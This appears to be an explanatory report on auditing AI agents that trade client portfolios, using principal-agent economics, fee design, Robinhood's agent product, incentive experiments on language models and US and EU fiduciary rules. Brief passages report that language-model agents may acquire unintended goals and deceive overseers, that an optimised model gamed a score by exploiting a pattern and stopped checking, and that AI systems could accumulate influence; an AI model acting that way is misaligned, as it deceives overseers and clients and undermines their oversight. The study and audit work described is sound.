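# Auditing AI agents that manage client portfolios when their methods are unobservable

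## The client, the manager and the AI agent

In portfolio management, a client such as a charity, a pension fund or a family gives money to a manager to invest on agreed terms. The manager picks the shares, bonds and other assets and reports the results. Large investors have long used automated systems for this, and more recently, as Semafor notes, they have begun to invest in AI agents. An AI agent here is a learned model, together with its instructions, data sources and tools, that can choose and place trades. The client sees what the account earned but not how the AI agent reached its decisions, and often the manager does not see this either. Auditing such an agent means checking whether it is faithful, meaning that it pursues the client's stated aims with the promised care and serves no undisclosed interest or objective.

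### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a principal and an agent that acts on the principal's behalf. The client is a principal and the manager is its agent. Problems arise when the agent knows things the principal does not.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, distinguish hidden information from hidden action. Hidden information, which economists also call adverse selection, is what the agent knows about itself before the contract begins. For instance, a manager may know that its good record was the work of an employee who has since left. Hidden action, or moral hazard, is what the agent does after the contract begins that the principal can't see, such as skipping the research it promised.

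Their example of hidden action is a gold miner whose employer can see what the miner finds but not how hard the miner works. A miner who works hard makes a $2,000 find with probability two-thirds and a $500 find otherwise. A miner who shirks makes the $2,000 find with probability only one-third. If the employer initially thinks hard work and shirking are equally likely, a $2,000 find raises the probability of hard work to just two-thirds. An employer who took such a find as proof of effort would therefore be wrong a third of the time.

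The standard model goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström, and Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, restate it for asset managers. The principal observes an outcome Y and makes a payment s(Y) that depends on it. The agent chooses the effort e that maximises

E[u(s(Y)) | e] − c(e),

where u is the value that the agent places on the payment and c(e) is what the effort costs the agent. Effort changes the odds of a good outcome, but the payment cannot depend on effort directly, because the principal never observes it. The principal's only lever in this model is the way it ties pay to results.

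### The foundation's account

In a hypothetical example, a foundation places $10 million with a licensed manager, whose AI agent trades the account. The two parties sign a mandate, the written statement of the client's aims, limits, benchmark and permitted investments. The foundation compares its results with the benchmark, a passive portfolio of 60% global shares and 40% bonds. It must pay out $500,000 in 18 months. The manager charges 0.5% a year plus 20% of any return above the benchmark, and claims to beat the benchmark by 2% a year.

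Suppose global shares return 9% and bonds 1.5% in the first year. The benchmark then returns 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 1.5% = 6%. If the account grows to $10.8 million before fees, it has returned 8%. The excess return, which is the portfolio's return minus the benchmark's over the same period, is 2%, or $200,000. The manager's fee is roughly $50,000 plus $40,000.

One year doesn't show how steady the excess return is. Suppose it is +7%, −3%, −1%, +4% and +3% over five years, which averages 2%. The squared differences from that average add up to 64; dividing by four (one less than the number of years) and taking the square root gives 4%. This is the tracking error, the standard deviation of the yearly excess returns, and it equals the mandate's 4% limit. The information ratio is the average yearly excess return divided by the tracking error, here 2 / 4 = 0.5. A manager who earned the same 2% with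 a tracking error of 2% would have a ratio of 1.

Tracking error treats unexpectedly good and unexpectedly bad returns alike, and none of the three measures accounts for the $500,000 payment. An account could have a respectable information ratio and still have to sell shares at a bad time to raise the cash.

They are also noisy, which is the first reason a portfolio is hard to audit. A manager that fully delivered what it claimed still lost to the benchmark in two of those five years, which is ordinary. If yearly excess returns follow a bell curve with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 4%, the account falls short of the benchmark in about 31% of years. A manager with no skill and the same tracking error also beats the benchmark by 2% or more in about 31% of years. The gold mine is easier to audit because the employer can count many finds in a season.

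Disclosing the method could help the client get around the noise, but it can also destroy the method's value. Suppose the AI agent buys shares in small companies whenever a certain pattern appears in their accounts. Anyone who learns the rule can buy first, and the price will have risen before the foundation's order arrives. An honest manager therefore has a good reason to keep its method secret, but a dishonest manager can give the same reason, so the client learns very little from the refusal alone.

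### From client to provider

When a manager uses an AI agent, there is more than one delegation. Kurz and colleagues call this arrangement nested, because the manager works for the client as an agent but acts as a principal when it hands work to the AI system. There is usually a fourth party, the provider, which supplies or hosts the model that the AI agent runs on.

The client cannot see how much work the manager does, what instructions the manager gives the AI agent, or how far those instructions favour the manager's own revenue. The manager could instruct the software to find the best service for the client that leaves the manager no worse off than under some reference service, or to find the most profitable service that the client will tolerate. Kurz and colleagues point out that a client who sees only the resulting recommendation cannot tell which instruction produced it. They simulated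 eight decisions under four made-up mandates, with a declared weight on each side's interests. In six of the eight, the software chose a higher tier of service than the one best for the client. The client gave up between €1,178 and €2,264, and the manager gained between €3,062 and €10,381.

The manager also lacks some information, because it knows only the needs that the client discloses. In the same simulation, omitting the client's liabilities from the software's inputs led to two breaches of liquidity requirements, even though the software correctly optimised the inputs it received. If the foundation's manager forgot to enter the $500,000 payment, for example, the AI agent would invest the money as if nothing were due, without any fault in the model. Kurz and colleagues wrote the mandates themselves, so their counts show how such errors arise but not how common they are.

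The manager can read the AI agent's instructions and see the orders it places, but cannot observe much of what happens in between. Many such systems consist of several models that pass work to one another. Each model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and what one has read does not automatically reach the next model or the person supervising. The parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, do not show a reader why it responded that way. Rauba and colleagues add that the supervisor sees only selected parts of the model's intermediate reasoning, or none of it.

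A provider supplies the AI agent's model, and the manager may not know what data the provider trained it on or whether the provider has changed it without changing its name. The provider may not know that the agent is managing a foundation's money. Computation also costs money, which creates a new way to shirk. Kurz and colleagues mention recent work by Sreenivas and Larson on contracts under which the delegated agent chooses its own language model and how much computation to use on each task. A manager that switches the foundation's account to a cheaper model saves money on every decision, and the quarterly report doesn't show the switch.

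The two papers disagree about whether the AI agent is an agent in the economist's sense, with interests of its own. Kurz and colleagues model it as an executor of its instructions, with no utility and no strategic choice of effort, so any departure from the instructions is an error that testing can find. Rauba and colleagues argue that agents built on language models can acquire goals that nobody gave them and can deceive the people who oversee them. Part of the evidence they cite comes from simulations in which models faced replacement, so it is unclear how often such behaviour occurs in live trading accounts. It is still safer not to build an audit on the executor assumption, because wrongly suspecting concealment wastes some effort, while wrongly ruling it out means trusting good behaviour in a test that may not carry over to the account.

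### An AI agent without a manager: Robinhood

The best-documented product in use has no manager between the client and the AI agent. In May 2026, Robinhood, a US broker for private investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account, separate from their other holdings (Robinhood, 2026). The AI agent can read the account's balances, positions and order history and can buy and sell shares on its own, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The customer gets a notification of each trade and can disconnect the AI agent at any time.

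At the end of September the company added Robinhood Agents, which needs no technical knowledge. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user named the AI agent, chose a model (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8), and typed instructions in plain English. An instruction can be as simple as an order for $200 of Ford shares. A function named Loops is meant for standing instructions, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold, but *Bróker global habilita agentes de IA que pueden operar e invertir* (iProUP, 2026) describes it as still in development. The AI agent again trades from its own account, and the user can cap how much it trades at a time and require approval of each trade. Roberts describes approval as opt-in, whereas *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot*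 (Hammer, 2026) reports that it is the default and that users may switch it off. The difference matters for oversight because many people never change a default.

Customers reportedly use AI agents heavily but keep only a tiny share of the platform's money in the agents' accounts. By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts, all through the more technical version from May. Roberts writes that AI agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day. finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) and iProUP both describe the same figure as uses of Robinhood's tools, which would include looking up a price. Their reading is more likely, because 30 million trades would mean some 200 per account every day. Customers held over $250 million in these accounts according to the newest figure, which comes from the company's earnings call of 27 October,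 transcribed in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is less than a tenth of one percent of the $383 billion that Robinhood (2026) reports for the whole platform at the end of October.

The foundation's position is quite different from that of a Robinhood customer, who writes the instructions, picks the model and can read every order as it happens. Nobody has promised that customer any skill. Robinhood states in its May terms that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the connected AI agents and that the customer carries all the risk. Hammer reports the same of the newer in-app version. It is still unclear who would be legally liable. The foundation pays a licensed firm for judgement and supervision, which gives it a promise to enforce, but it never sees the instructions and can observe much less than the Robinhood customer.

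### Three kinds of opacity

People call a method a "black box" for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

The manager may be keeping the method secret. In that case, the instructions, the list of signals and the trading rules are written down in a file. An independent auditor under a duty of confidentiality could read that file without making it public, but would need the manager's permission.

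In other cases, nobody has recorded the method. Perhaps an employee overrode the AI agent by telephone, or the agent acted on a news feed that no one saved. Six months later, even a willing manager can't recover the missing material, and even a sincere account is a reconstruction. Only steps taken before the trade would have helped.

A learned model can also be hard to understand even when it is fully visible. Someone who holds the parameters can repeat every calculation that led to an order and still be unable to say why the model sold bonds. Rauba and colleagues write that parameter values can be read directly, but the procedures they carry out become hard to reconstruct in large models. They also consider an AI agent's explanation of its reasons to be typically composed after the fact, so asking for one does not settle the matter. Even with permission to inspect the model and good records,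 the auditor has to work from the agent's behaviour or from what partial study of its internals can reveal.

All of these problems can affect one account at the same time. If the provider keeps the model's parameters private, the manager cannot see them, and would not have understood them anyway. A manager that answers every query with "the model is a black box" may be describing a real limit or hiding the fact that it never kept files. An auditor should find out which before accepting the answer.

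### Three audit questions

"Is the AI agent faithful?" is too broad to test in one go. It breaks up into narrower questions:

1. Did the AI agent keep to the mandate?
2. Did the manager and its AI agent supply the promised care and skill?
3. Is this the system that the manager described?

For the foundation, the mandate question is whether the manager followed the rules on permitted investments, the 4% limit on tracking error and the cash for the $500,000 payment. An auditor can answer much of it from the account's holdings. Skill is harder to judge because of the noise described above, and evidence of care comes more from the manager's files and conduct than from the returns. To answer the identity question, the auditor needs evidence of which model is used, what instructions it has, and whether software makes the decisions at all.

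A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. An AI agent that merely copied the benchmark would stay within every limit, but the manager would collect 0.5% a year for skill the foundation never received. If a gifted employee secretly picked all the investments by hand, within the mandate, and beat the benchmark by 2%, the foundation would get its return but be wrong about where it came from. That return might stop when the employee resigned.

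An auditor cannot settle any of the three from the account's profit or loss. Suppose the AI agent, after careful analysis and within its limits, moves the account to 70% shares and 30% bonds. Shares then fall 20% while bonds stay flat. The account loses 14% and the benchmark 12%, so the foundation loses $1.4 million, which is $200,000 more than it would have lost by matching the benchmark, even though the AI agent has been faithful throughout. Now suppose instead that the manager has instructed the AI agent to put $1 million into a small company in which the manager's owners secretly hold a stake. The company's shares rise 30% in a year when the benchmark and the rest of the account stay flat. The foundation is $300,000 ahead and the manager collects a performance fee of $60,000, even though the manager has used the client's money to support its owners' investment.

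## What payment for results can and cannot secure

An account's profit cannot show whether the manager was faithful, but paying for profit may still give the manager a reason to be. The foundation already pays the manager 20% of any return above the benchmark. An audit would cost extra, so the foundation could reasonably ask first whether a well-designed fee would be enough to keep the manager faithful.

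### Holmström's contract problem

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the best contract for a principal who sees only the outcome Y. The principal chooses a payment rule s(Y), and the effort e that it hopes to bring about, so as to maximise

E[v(Y − s(Y)) | e],

where v is the value that the principal places on what remains after the payment. Two constraints limit the choice. The participation constraint,

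E[u(s(Y)) | e] − c(e) ≥ ū,

means that the contract must be worth at least ū, the value of the agent's best alternative, or the agent will turn it down. Under the incentive constraint, e must also be the effort that the agent would choose for itself, so the foundation will get whatever amount of research suits the manager best under the fee.

If the manager is indifferent to risk, the foundation can motivate it at no extra cost. The manager could pay the foundation a fixed sum and keep the whole excess return, good or bad. It would then bear the full loss from its own laziness, and Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent. Most managers dislike risk, however, and want compensation for bearing it. This makes strong incentives expensive, so the best available contract is a compromise between motivating the manager and insuring it against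 risk.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström gives the solution for an agent who can only work hard (H) or shirk (L):

1 / u′(s(Y)) = λ + μ [1 − f_L(Y) / f_H(Y)].

Here f_H and f_L are the probabilities (or densities) of the outcome under hard work and shirking, and λ and μ are positive constants that come from the two constraints. The left side rises with pay, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer agent. The contract therefore gives a bonus for outcomes that are more likely under hard work and a penalty for those that are more likely under shirking. In the gold mine, a hard worker is twice as likely as a shirker to make a $2,000 find, so that find should earn a bonus.

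The evidence from a portfolio is much weaker. Suppose that proper research gives the foundation's account an expected excess return of 2%, that skipping it gives zero, and that the tracking error is 4% either way. If returns follow a bell curve, an excess return of 2% in one year is only 1.13 times as likely with the research as without it. Even a 7% excess return is only about twice as likely.

This is why Holmström's second result matters to anyone considering an audit. The informativeness principle states that an additional signal Z can improve the contract if and only if it carries information about effort that Y does not already carry. Z is useless when the joint probability of Y and Z splits into two factors,

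f(Y, Z; e) = g(Y, Z) · h(Y, e),

because effort then enters only through Y. Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If it is possible to tell whether the part that failed was one he maintains, the contract should use that fact and pay him more when it wasn't. On the other hand, if a householder's precautions affect only the chance of a burglary and not the size of the loss, the size tells the insurer nothing about the precautions. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest.

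The benchmark's return is informative to the foundation because it shows how much of the result came from the market. Dated research files are also informative if a manager who skipped the research would have trouble producing them. A polished explanation adds no information if the AI agent could have written it just as well without doing the research.

Economists regard the principle as one of the few general results about hidden action, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*. Even a very noisy signal has some value, since the contract can give it a small weight. But the principle doesn't measure that value, and it assumes the signal is free. Holmström warns that an informative signal may not help when the parties use only a simple form of contract, such as a fixed share of the result. Most performance fees in fund management have a simple form.

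### Why a larger share may change nothing

A portfolio manager, unlike the repairman, can change the size of the bet. Suppose the foundation's fee is symmetric, so that the manager receives 10% of any excess return and pays the foundation 10% of any shortfall. The AI agent's research favours shares, and the manager moves $2 million from bonds to shares. If shares beat bonds by ten percentage points, the account beats the benchmark by $200,000 and the manager receives $20,000. If shares lag by ten points, the manager pays $20,000.

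The foundation now doubles the manager's share to 20%, hoping for better research. The manager responds by moving only $1 million. The same ten-point difference now produces a gain or loss of $100,000, of which the manager's share is still $20,000. Good research is worth as much to the manager as before, so the manager has no reason to do more of it. The foundation's gain in the good case falls from $180,000 to $80,000.

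Gómez and Sharma (2003), in *Portfolio delegation under short-selling constraints*, set out the algebra. There is one risky asset, whose return has mean 0 and variance 1, and a bond that returns nothing and serves as the benchmark. Effort e gives the manager a signal y, equal to the asset's return plus noise with variance 1/e. After seeing the signal, the manager expects a return of e·y/(1 + e) with variance 1/(1 + e). A manager with risk aversion a who receives a share α of the excess return then chooses the position

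θ = e·y / (a·α).

The manager's own exposure is α·θ = e·y/a, which doesn't depend on the share α. The share therefore affects neither the manager's expected utility nor the choice of effort. The manager works until the marginal cost of effort equals 1/[2(1 + e)]. If effort were visible, the parties could agree on the efficient level, where the marginal cost equals (1 + r)/[2(1 + e)] and r is the manager's risk aversion divided by the investor's. If the two are equally risk averse, the right-hand side is twice as large for the same e, and no choice of α closes the gap.

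The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the fee is linear and symmetric, that the manager can borrow and sell short (sell borrowed assets) without limit and without moving prices, and that the manager's risk aversion doesn't change with wealth. It also assumes a single period, so the manager gives no thought to losing the account or attracting new clients.

Stoughton (1993), in *Moral Hazard and the Portfolio Management Problem*, found that linear contracts lead to a serious lack of effort by managers, and that quadratic contracts, which include a squared term, can overcome it. He took quadratic contracts from Bhattacharya and Pfleiderer's 1985 model of screening managers by ability. Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2009), in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, think Stoughton's claim that these contracts come close to the ideal for a nearly risk-neutral investor depends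 on an unfortunate choice of utility scale, which makes any two outcomes look alike as risk aversion falls. They also doubt that managers can predict their own performance. If managers cannot, asking them to sort themselves by ability would favour the naive.

Admati and Pfleiderer (1997), in *Does It All Add Up?*, extended the criticism to benchmarks. They found that the usual benchmark-adjusted fees don't help to induce effort and generally lead to the wrong portfolio for the investor. The informativeness principle recommends using the benchmark to filter out luck, but a portfolio manager can undo this by trading the benchmark. If the fee subtracts the benchmark's return, the manager can hold more of the benchmark, which cancels the subtraction and tilts the client's portfolio. Stanford Graduate School of Business summarises the estimated cost as 20% to 50% of the value of the manager's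 information. But in the model in *Carrot and stick*, a later paper, investors who pay symmetric fees tied to an appropriate benchmark obtain nearly all of that value. A lot therefore depends on whether the benchmark suits the client, so the foundation should choose its 60/40 mix for its own needs, not because the mix is common.

### Trading limits and one-sided fees

Limits on trading restore some of the fee's power to motivate the search for strong signals. Suppose the mandate caps the move from bonds to stocks at $1 million. With a 10% share of returns, a manager who finds a strong signal would like to move $2 million. The cap halves that move, so a ten-point difference between stock and bond returns is worth $10,000 to the manager instead of $20,000, and the manager has less reason to look for strong signals. With a 20% share, the manager wants to move only $1 million, which the cap allows,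 and the same difference is worth the full $20,000.

Gómez and Sharma prove that under any finite limit on short sales, effort rises with the manager's share. In their numerical results, the best share is higher than risk-sharing alone would justify, and the difference grows as the limit tightens or the manager becomes more risk averse. Such limits are common. In a 2001 survey they cite, about 70% of US mutual funds said they did not permit short sales, and over 90% ruled out buying with borrowed money.

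Dybvig and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular form of fee. Their optimal contract includes a list of permitted portfolios as well as a payment rule, because a manager who can trade freely can undo the payment rule. When the investor can see the manager's information but not the effort behind it, the best fee is a proportion of the portfolio plus a share of the return above the benchmark. When the investor also cannot see the information, the manager has a reason to understate it and trade too timidly. The contract must then pay extra for acting on strong signals. Otherwise, the investor may pay active fees to a "closet indexer", a manager who quietly copies the benchmark.

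The foundation's 4% limit on tracking error is thus part of the incentive as well as a protection. The limit works only if somebody checks the holdings, so even a client who relies on the fee needs some inspection.

The foundation's actual fee also differs from the one in these models, because the manager shares in gains but pays nothing for shortfalls. A bigger active position raises the fee if the account finishes ahead and never lowers it, since the fee is zero after a shortfall of any size. A manager with no skill and a tracking error of 4% can expect a performance fee of about $32,000 a year, and at 8% the expected fee doubles to $64,000. The manager therefore has a reason to take as much active risk as the limit allows, with or without research. Such fees also reward unskilled managers who imitate skill.

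US rules require mutual funds that charge performance fees to use symmetric ones, according to Gómez and Sharma. In a 2001 study they cite, under 2% of funds charged performance fees, though these funds held 10.5% of the industry's assets. They had better risk-adjusted performance than other funds, which may be because the fees induce effort or because better managers choose them. The foundation could ask for a symmetric fee, but a manager would probably want a higher fixed fee in return for the added risk.

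### Rewarding only what is measured

A manager has several duties, and the portfolio's return measures performance on only some of them. *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies pay for such jobs.

It helps to begin with a single task and a linear fee, for an agent who has no way to rescale the result. Holmström's lecture gives the best share as

α* = 1 / (1 + r·σ²·c″),

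where r is now the agent's own risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure, and c″ is how quickly the marginal cost of effort rises. If r·σ²·c″ is 4, the best share is 20%. A better measure with half the standard deviation would cut the product to 1 and raise the best share to 50%. Precise measurement makes strong incentives cheaper.

This reasoning can mislead when the manager has two tasks. The foundation's manager can spend an hour looking for better returns or checking that the account could survive a crash and still pay out $500,000. Returns appear in every quarterly report, but the foundation can't see that the check was neglected until there is a crash. If spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on the other, giving the manager a larger share of the return draws effort away from the check. It is then best to pay less for returns than their value alone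 would justify, even if they could be measured perfectly. If every hour spent on returns is an hour taken from the check, and the check is essential but can't be measured at all, the best performance fee is zero. The manager will still do some work without a fee if, like most people, it doesn't dislike the first few hours.

Holmström's main example is the US bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales every day and rewarded them for selling more products to existing customers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

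The foundation can cut the manager's 20% share, which weakens the incentive to pursue returns, or it can start measuring the neglected duty. Regular audits that confirm the reserve for the $500,000 payment is in place measure that duty and make the 20% share less dangerous.

### When software does the work

The AI agent receives none of the foundation's fee, but the fee can affect how much the manager spends on the model. Suppose a better model would cost the manager an extra $10,000 a year and add 0.2%, or $20,000, to the account's expected return. The upgrade would be worthwhile for the foundation and the manager combined, but the manager's performance fee would give it at most $4,000 of the gain, so it will stay with the cheaper model unless it fears losing the client.

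Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model this choice. The agent secretly picks a language model and a budget of tokens, the small units of text that such a model reads and writes and for which providers usually charge. The principal sees only the quality of the result and pays the agent a share α of its value. With model m and x tokens, quality is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

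so it rises quickly at first and levels off at a ceiling M. If a token costs c (as a fraction of the value of one point of quality), the agent spends nothing on a model until its share exceeds τ = c/(M·k). Above that point, it buys (1/k)·ln(α/τ) tokens. If there were only one model, the principal's best offer would be a share of √τ. With two models there is usually a threshold at which the agent switches from the cheap one to the good one.

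For example, suppose the cheap model has a ceiling of 50% accuracy and τ = 0.01, and the good model has a ceiling of 90% and τ = 0.04. The agent switches to the good model at a share of about 17%. At a 10% share, it uses the cheap model and delivers 45% accuracy, and the principal keeps nine-tenths of the value, or 40.5 points. At a 20% share, it uses the good model and delivers 72%, and the principal keeps 57.6 points. In the portfolio example, doubling the share changed nothing because the agent could offset it by halving its position. This agent has no position to halve, so doubling the share changes its hidden choice of model.

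Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairs of openly available models on MATH and MMLU-Pro, two sets of test questions. They then let a simulated principal and a simulated agent learn by trial and error, and both settled close to the predicted contract and response. The two were designed to seek payment, so the experiment shows that the contract can work on a party that wants money, such as a manager. The contract also relies on prompt and fairly exact measurement of quality, which is easier for test questions with known answers than for a trade that may look like a mistake for years before it pays off.

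Paying the provider per token creates a different problem, because the provider earns more if the model writes at length on a simple question and can save money by secretly substituting a weaker model. A fixed price per decision would remove the incentive to write at length, but the provider could still save money by substituting a weaker model.

### Experiments on language models

Whether a payment or a score can influence the model itself is an empirical question. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies it with a text game. Each player has a case to decide, and one of the options is secretly unsafe. A player can answer an easy question for 0.35 points, or give up those points and pay a cost k to learn which option is unsafe in another player's case. The information helps the other player and the team, but the player who buys it bears the whole cost.

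In one experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the model bought the information and failed if it didn't. The model received a share α of a one-point team prize, so a player interested only in its own score should buy whenever α is greater than 0.35 + k. Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine costs.

Three models switched to buying the information close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never bought it when the share was just below the boundary and always bought it when the share was just above. Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, bought it more than half the time at every setting. Fable bought it in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own score, and Opus in 46.3%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In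 some of their stated reasons, they acknowledged the loss and put the other player's safety first.

Fable was not diligent in every version of the game. In one with no scripted partner, it acquired the information in 55.6% of cases when it was free, in 5.6% when it cost 0.15 and never when it cost 0.40. Its team did not succeed once. Willingness to supply costly effort evidently depends on the setting, so a manager can't infer it for a trading account from a game about something else.

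Malenfant also tried to improve the models by optimising their instructions for a higher score. For Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which it bought information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this game, the option with the highest visible value had always been the unsafe one, and the new instructions exploited that pattern. When Malenfant broke the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. The score had rewarded the team's success but not the checking that was supposed to produce it. A manager who tunes an AI agent on past excess returns runs the same risk, because the agent may learn a pattern that held in those years and stop doing the research.

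In these games, earning points was the stated goal. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested whether mentioning incentives helps when a model already has an ordinary job to do, using two models and 60 office-type tasks with checkable results, for 240 runs in all. Incentive wording had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), though a sample of this size could miss a small one. Changing the resources that the system gave the model raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100% (p = 0.008), at 4.8 times the cost. Successes per unit of cost fell from 0.60 to 0.21, so the extra spending makes sense only where a failure is expensive.

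Su's explanation is that an incentive works only if it affects what the model can do or how it decides. A promised bonus that the model cannot spend does neither. The foundation would benefit more from a contract that sets a minimum model and computing budget than from having the manager tell the AI agent that it will share in the profits. The manager controls that budget, and an auditor can check it if the provider's bills and usage records are available.

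### The dispute over learned objectives

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether principal-agent theory applies to AI systems that may have learned their own objectives. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the theory applies and is reassuring. Its measure of the harm from hidden conduct is the agency rent, which is what the agent gains beyond the minimum it would have accepted. Hanson argues that the AI researcher Paul Christiano's account of AI risk implies enormous rents, while economists have found modest ones.

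*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a post that Tom Davidson co-wrote, reports Christiano's reply. He expects AI systems to earn ordinary rents, but thinks they could accumulate influence from those rents and later come into conflict with people. Principal-agent models don't cover what an agent does with its earnings after the job, so they neither support nor refute his view.

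The post also lists reasons to distrust the models even for the job they were built to do. They usually assume that the principal is at least as capable as the agent, and after a long search the authors found only two papers that assume the reverse. Small changes in assumptions also change the results a great deal. The models assume that courts can enforce the contract and that the agent works for pay. The authors consider the assumption about pay the least serious problem, since computing time could replace wages for a system that valued it. They think it would be worthwhile for economists to build new models on that basis to estimate rents.

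Whether a reward is useful also depends on whether the AI agent only carries out instructions, as Kurz and colleagues assume. Their model replaces the payment rule with a specification, which contains the objective, the permitted choices and the information the agent may use. If they are right, no fee can improve the agent's conduct, and the manager should put its effort into writing better instructions. If Rauba and colleagues are right, a reward might work in principle, but the manager would first have to find out what the agent values. In both cases, the theory is a good guide to how the manager and the provider behave, because they are firms that want money, but it is only a source of hypotheses about the AI agent.

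The most serious objection in the post is that the principal may not have thought of every action the agent could take. Nearly all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows all the possible actions but can't see which one the agent took. The economist Daniel Garrett told the authors that it is easy to write a model in which the principal rewards an outcome without realising that a harmful action can also produce it. He suggested that economists rarely do so because the conclusion is so immediate. The foundation is in this position whenever the AI agent can beat the benchmark in a way that neither the foundation nor the manager has considered, because the fee pays for the excess return however the AI agent obtains it.

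## Legal duties and a mandate that can be checked

Because the fee cannot rule out harmful ways of beating the benchmark, the foundation also needs rules about how the manager may invest its money. The law supplies some of these rules, and the foundation has to write the rest into the mandate in a form an auditor can check.

### What US law requires of the manager

Under US federal law, an investment adviser is a fiduciary, which means it must not put its own interests ahead of its client's. The main guide to what this involves is the *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates advisers. The interpretation describes a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

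Under the duty of care, the adviser must give advice that is in the client's best interest, seek good terms when it chooses the broker for a trade, and monitor the account for as long as the relationship calls for it. It must also investigate investments well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. This includes conflicts that might sway the advice unconsciously, which matters for AI agents because their instructions can favour the manager's products without anyone at the firm intending it.

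The same duties apply to automated advisers, so a manager still has them when software chooses the trades. The SEC can establish a violation of section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act by proving simple negligence, but section 206(1) requires a culpable state of mind.

A client cannot waive the fiduciary duty, but the agreement between the parties determines what the duty covers. In an example the SEC gives, an institution hires an adviser to run a bond portfolio. The adviser must understand what the institution wants from those bonds, but not what it wants from the rest of its money. The SEC also thinks that an adviser with a specific institutional mandate does not have to update the client's objectives unless the agreement requires it.

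If the foundation's payment rises from $500,000 to $800,000 and nobody tells the manager, the manager may have had no duty to ask. The mandate should therefore require the manager to confirm the payment's amount and date every quarter, and the foundation to report any change at once. It should also state that its detailed limits add to the manager's general duties. Otherwise the manager might argue that it had agreed only to stay within those limits.

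### What supervisors check

The SEC applies these general duties to AI. In 2023 it proposed a more specific rule on "predictive data analytics", which was so broad that it covered some uses of spreadsheets with investors, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to Proskauer's *A "Super Intelligent" SEC Examination?* (2026).

In October 2026 the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. They refer to AI as "super intelligence", the federal government's new term, but the legal standards have not changed. The National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) quotes the checks for firms that use AI. Examiners will ask whether a firm's claims are fair and accurate, whether its operations and controls match what it told investors, and whether its algorithms produce advice consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies. These checks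 overlap with an audit of whether the AI agent keeps to the mandate and is the system that the manager described, but the foundation could not learn from them whether the manager has any skill.

Examiners will also look at whether advisers consider liquidity, time horizons and costs, including exit costs, and whether their recommendations fit clients' mandates. But Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026) lists advisers that the SEC has never examined among the continuing priorities, so a licence is not evidence that the SEC has examined the manager or reviewed the foundation's file.

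In October 2026 the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", because guidance may be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026). In January the division's director, Brian Daly, had said that AI models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement. The remark came from a speech about how advisers vote their clients' shares (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026), so it is uncertain how far the SEC would extend it to trading. A manager whose AI agent trades without human review should at least be able to explain why this is consistent with the manager's duty of care.

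### Suitability rules in the European Union

European law is more explicit about what happens when the manager lacks information. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a portfolio manager to obtain the information it needs about a client, including how much the client can afford to lose and how much risk the client will tolerate. Kurz and colleagues, who surveyed the law as of 30 September 2026, point to a supporting regulation that forbids recommendations when the necessary information is missing. The regulation also keeps the firm responsible for the suitability assessment when an automated system carries it out.

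In Switzerland, by contrast, a provider that cannot assess suitability must tell the client so beforehand, but the provision cited in Kurz and colleagues' survey does not forbid the service. An AI agent that works in both jurisdictions would therefore need to determine which rule applies. The survey concerns private and retail clients, and the EU rules make separate assumptions about professional clients, so a large foundation should find out which category its manager has put it in.

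The 2022 guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) go further into how firms should run the software. They call for firms to document their algorithms, test them, control changes to them and have someone inside the firm sign them off. They also cover reviewing cases where a firm picks the more expensive of two equivalent products. An auditor of an EU manager can therefore ask for a design document, test results and a list of approved changes, and treat their absence as a finding in itself.

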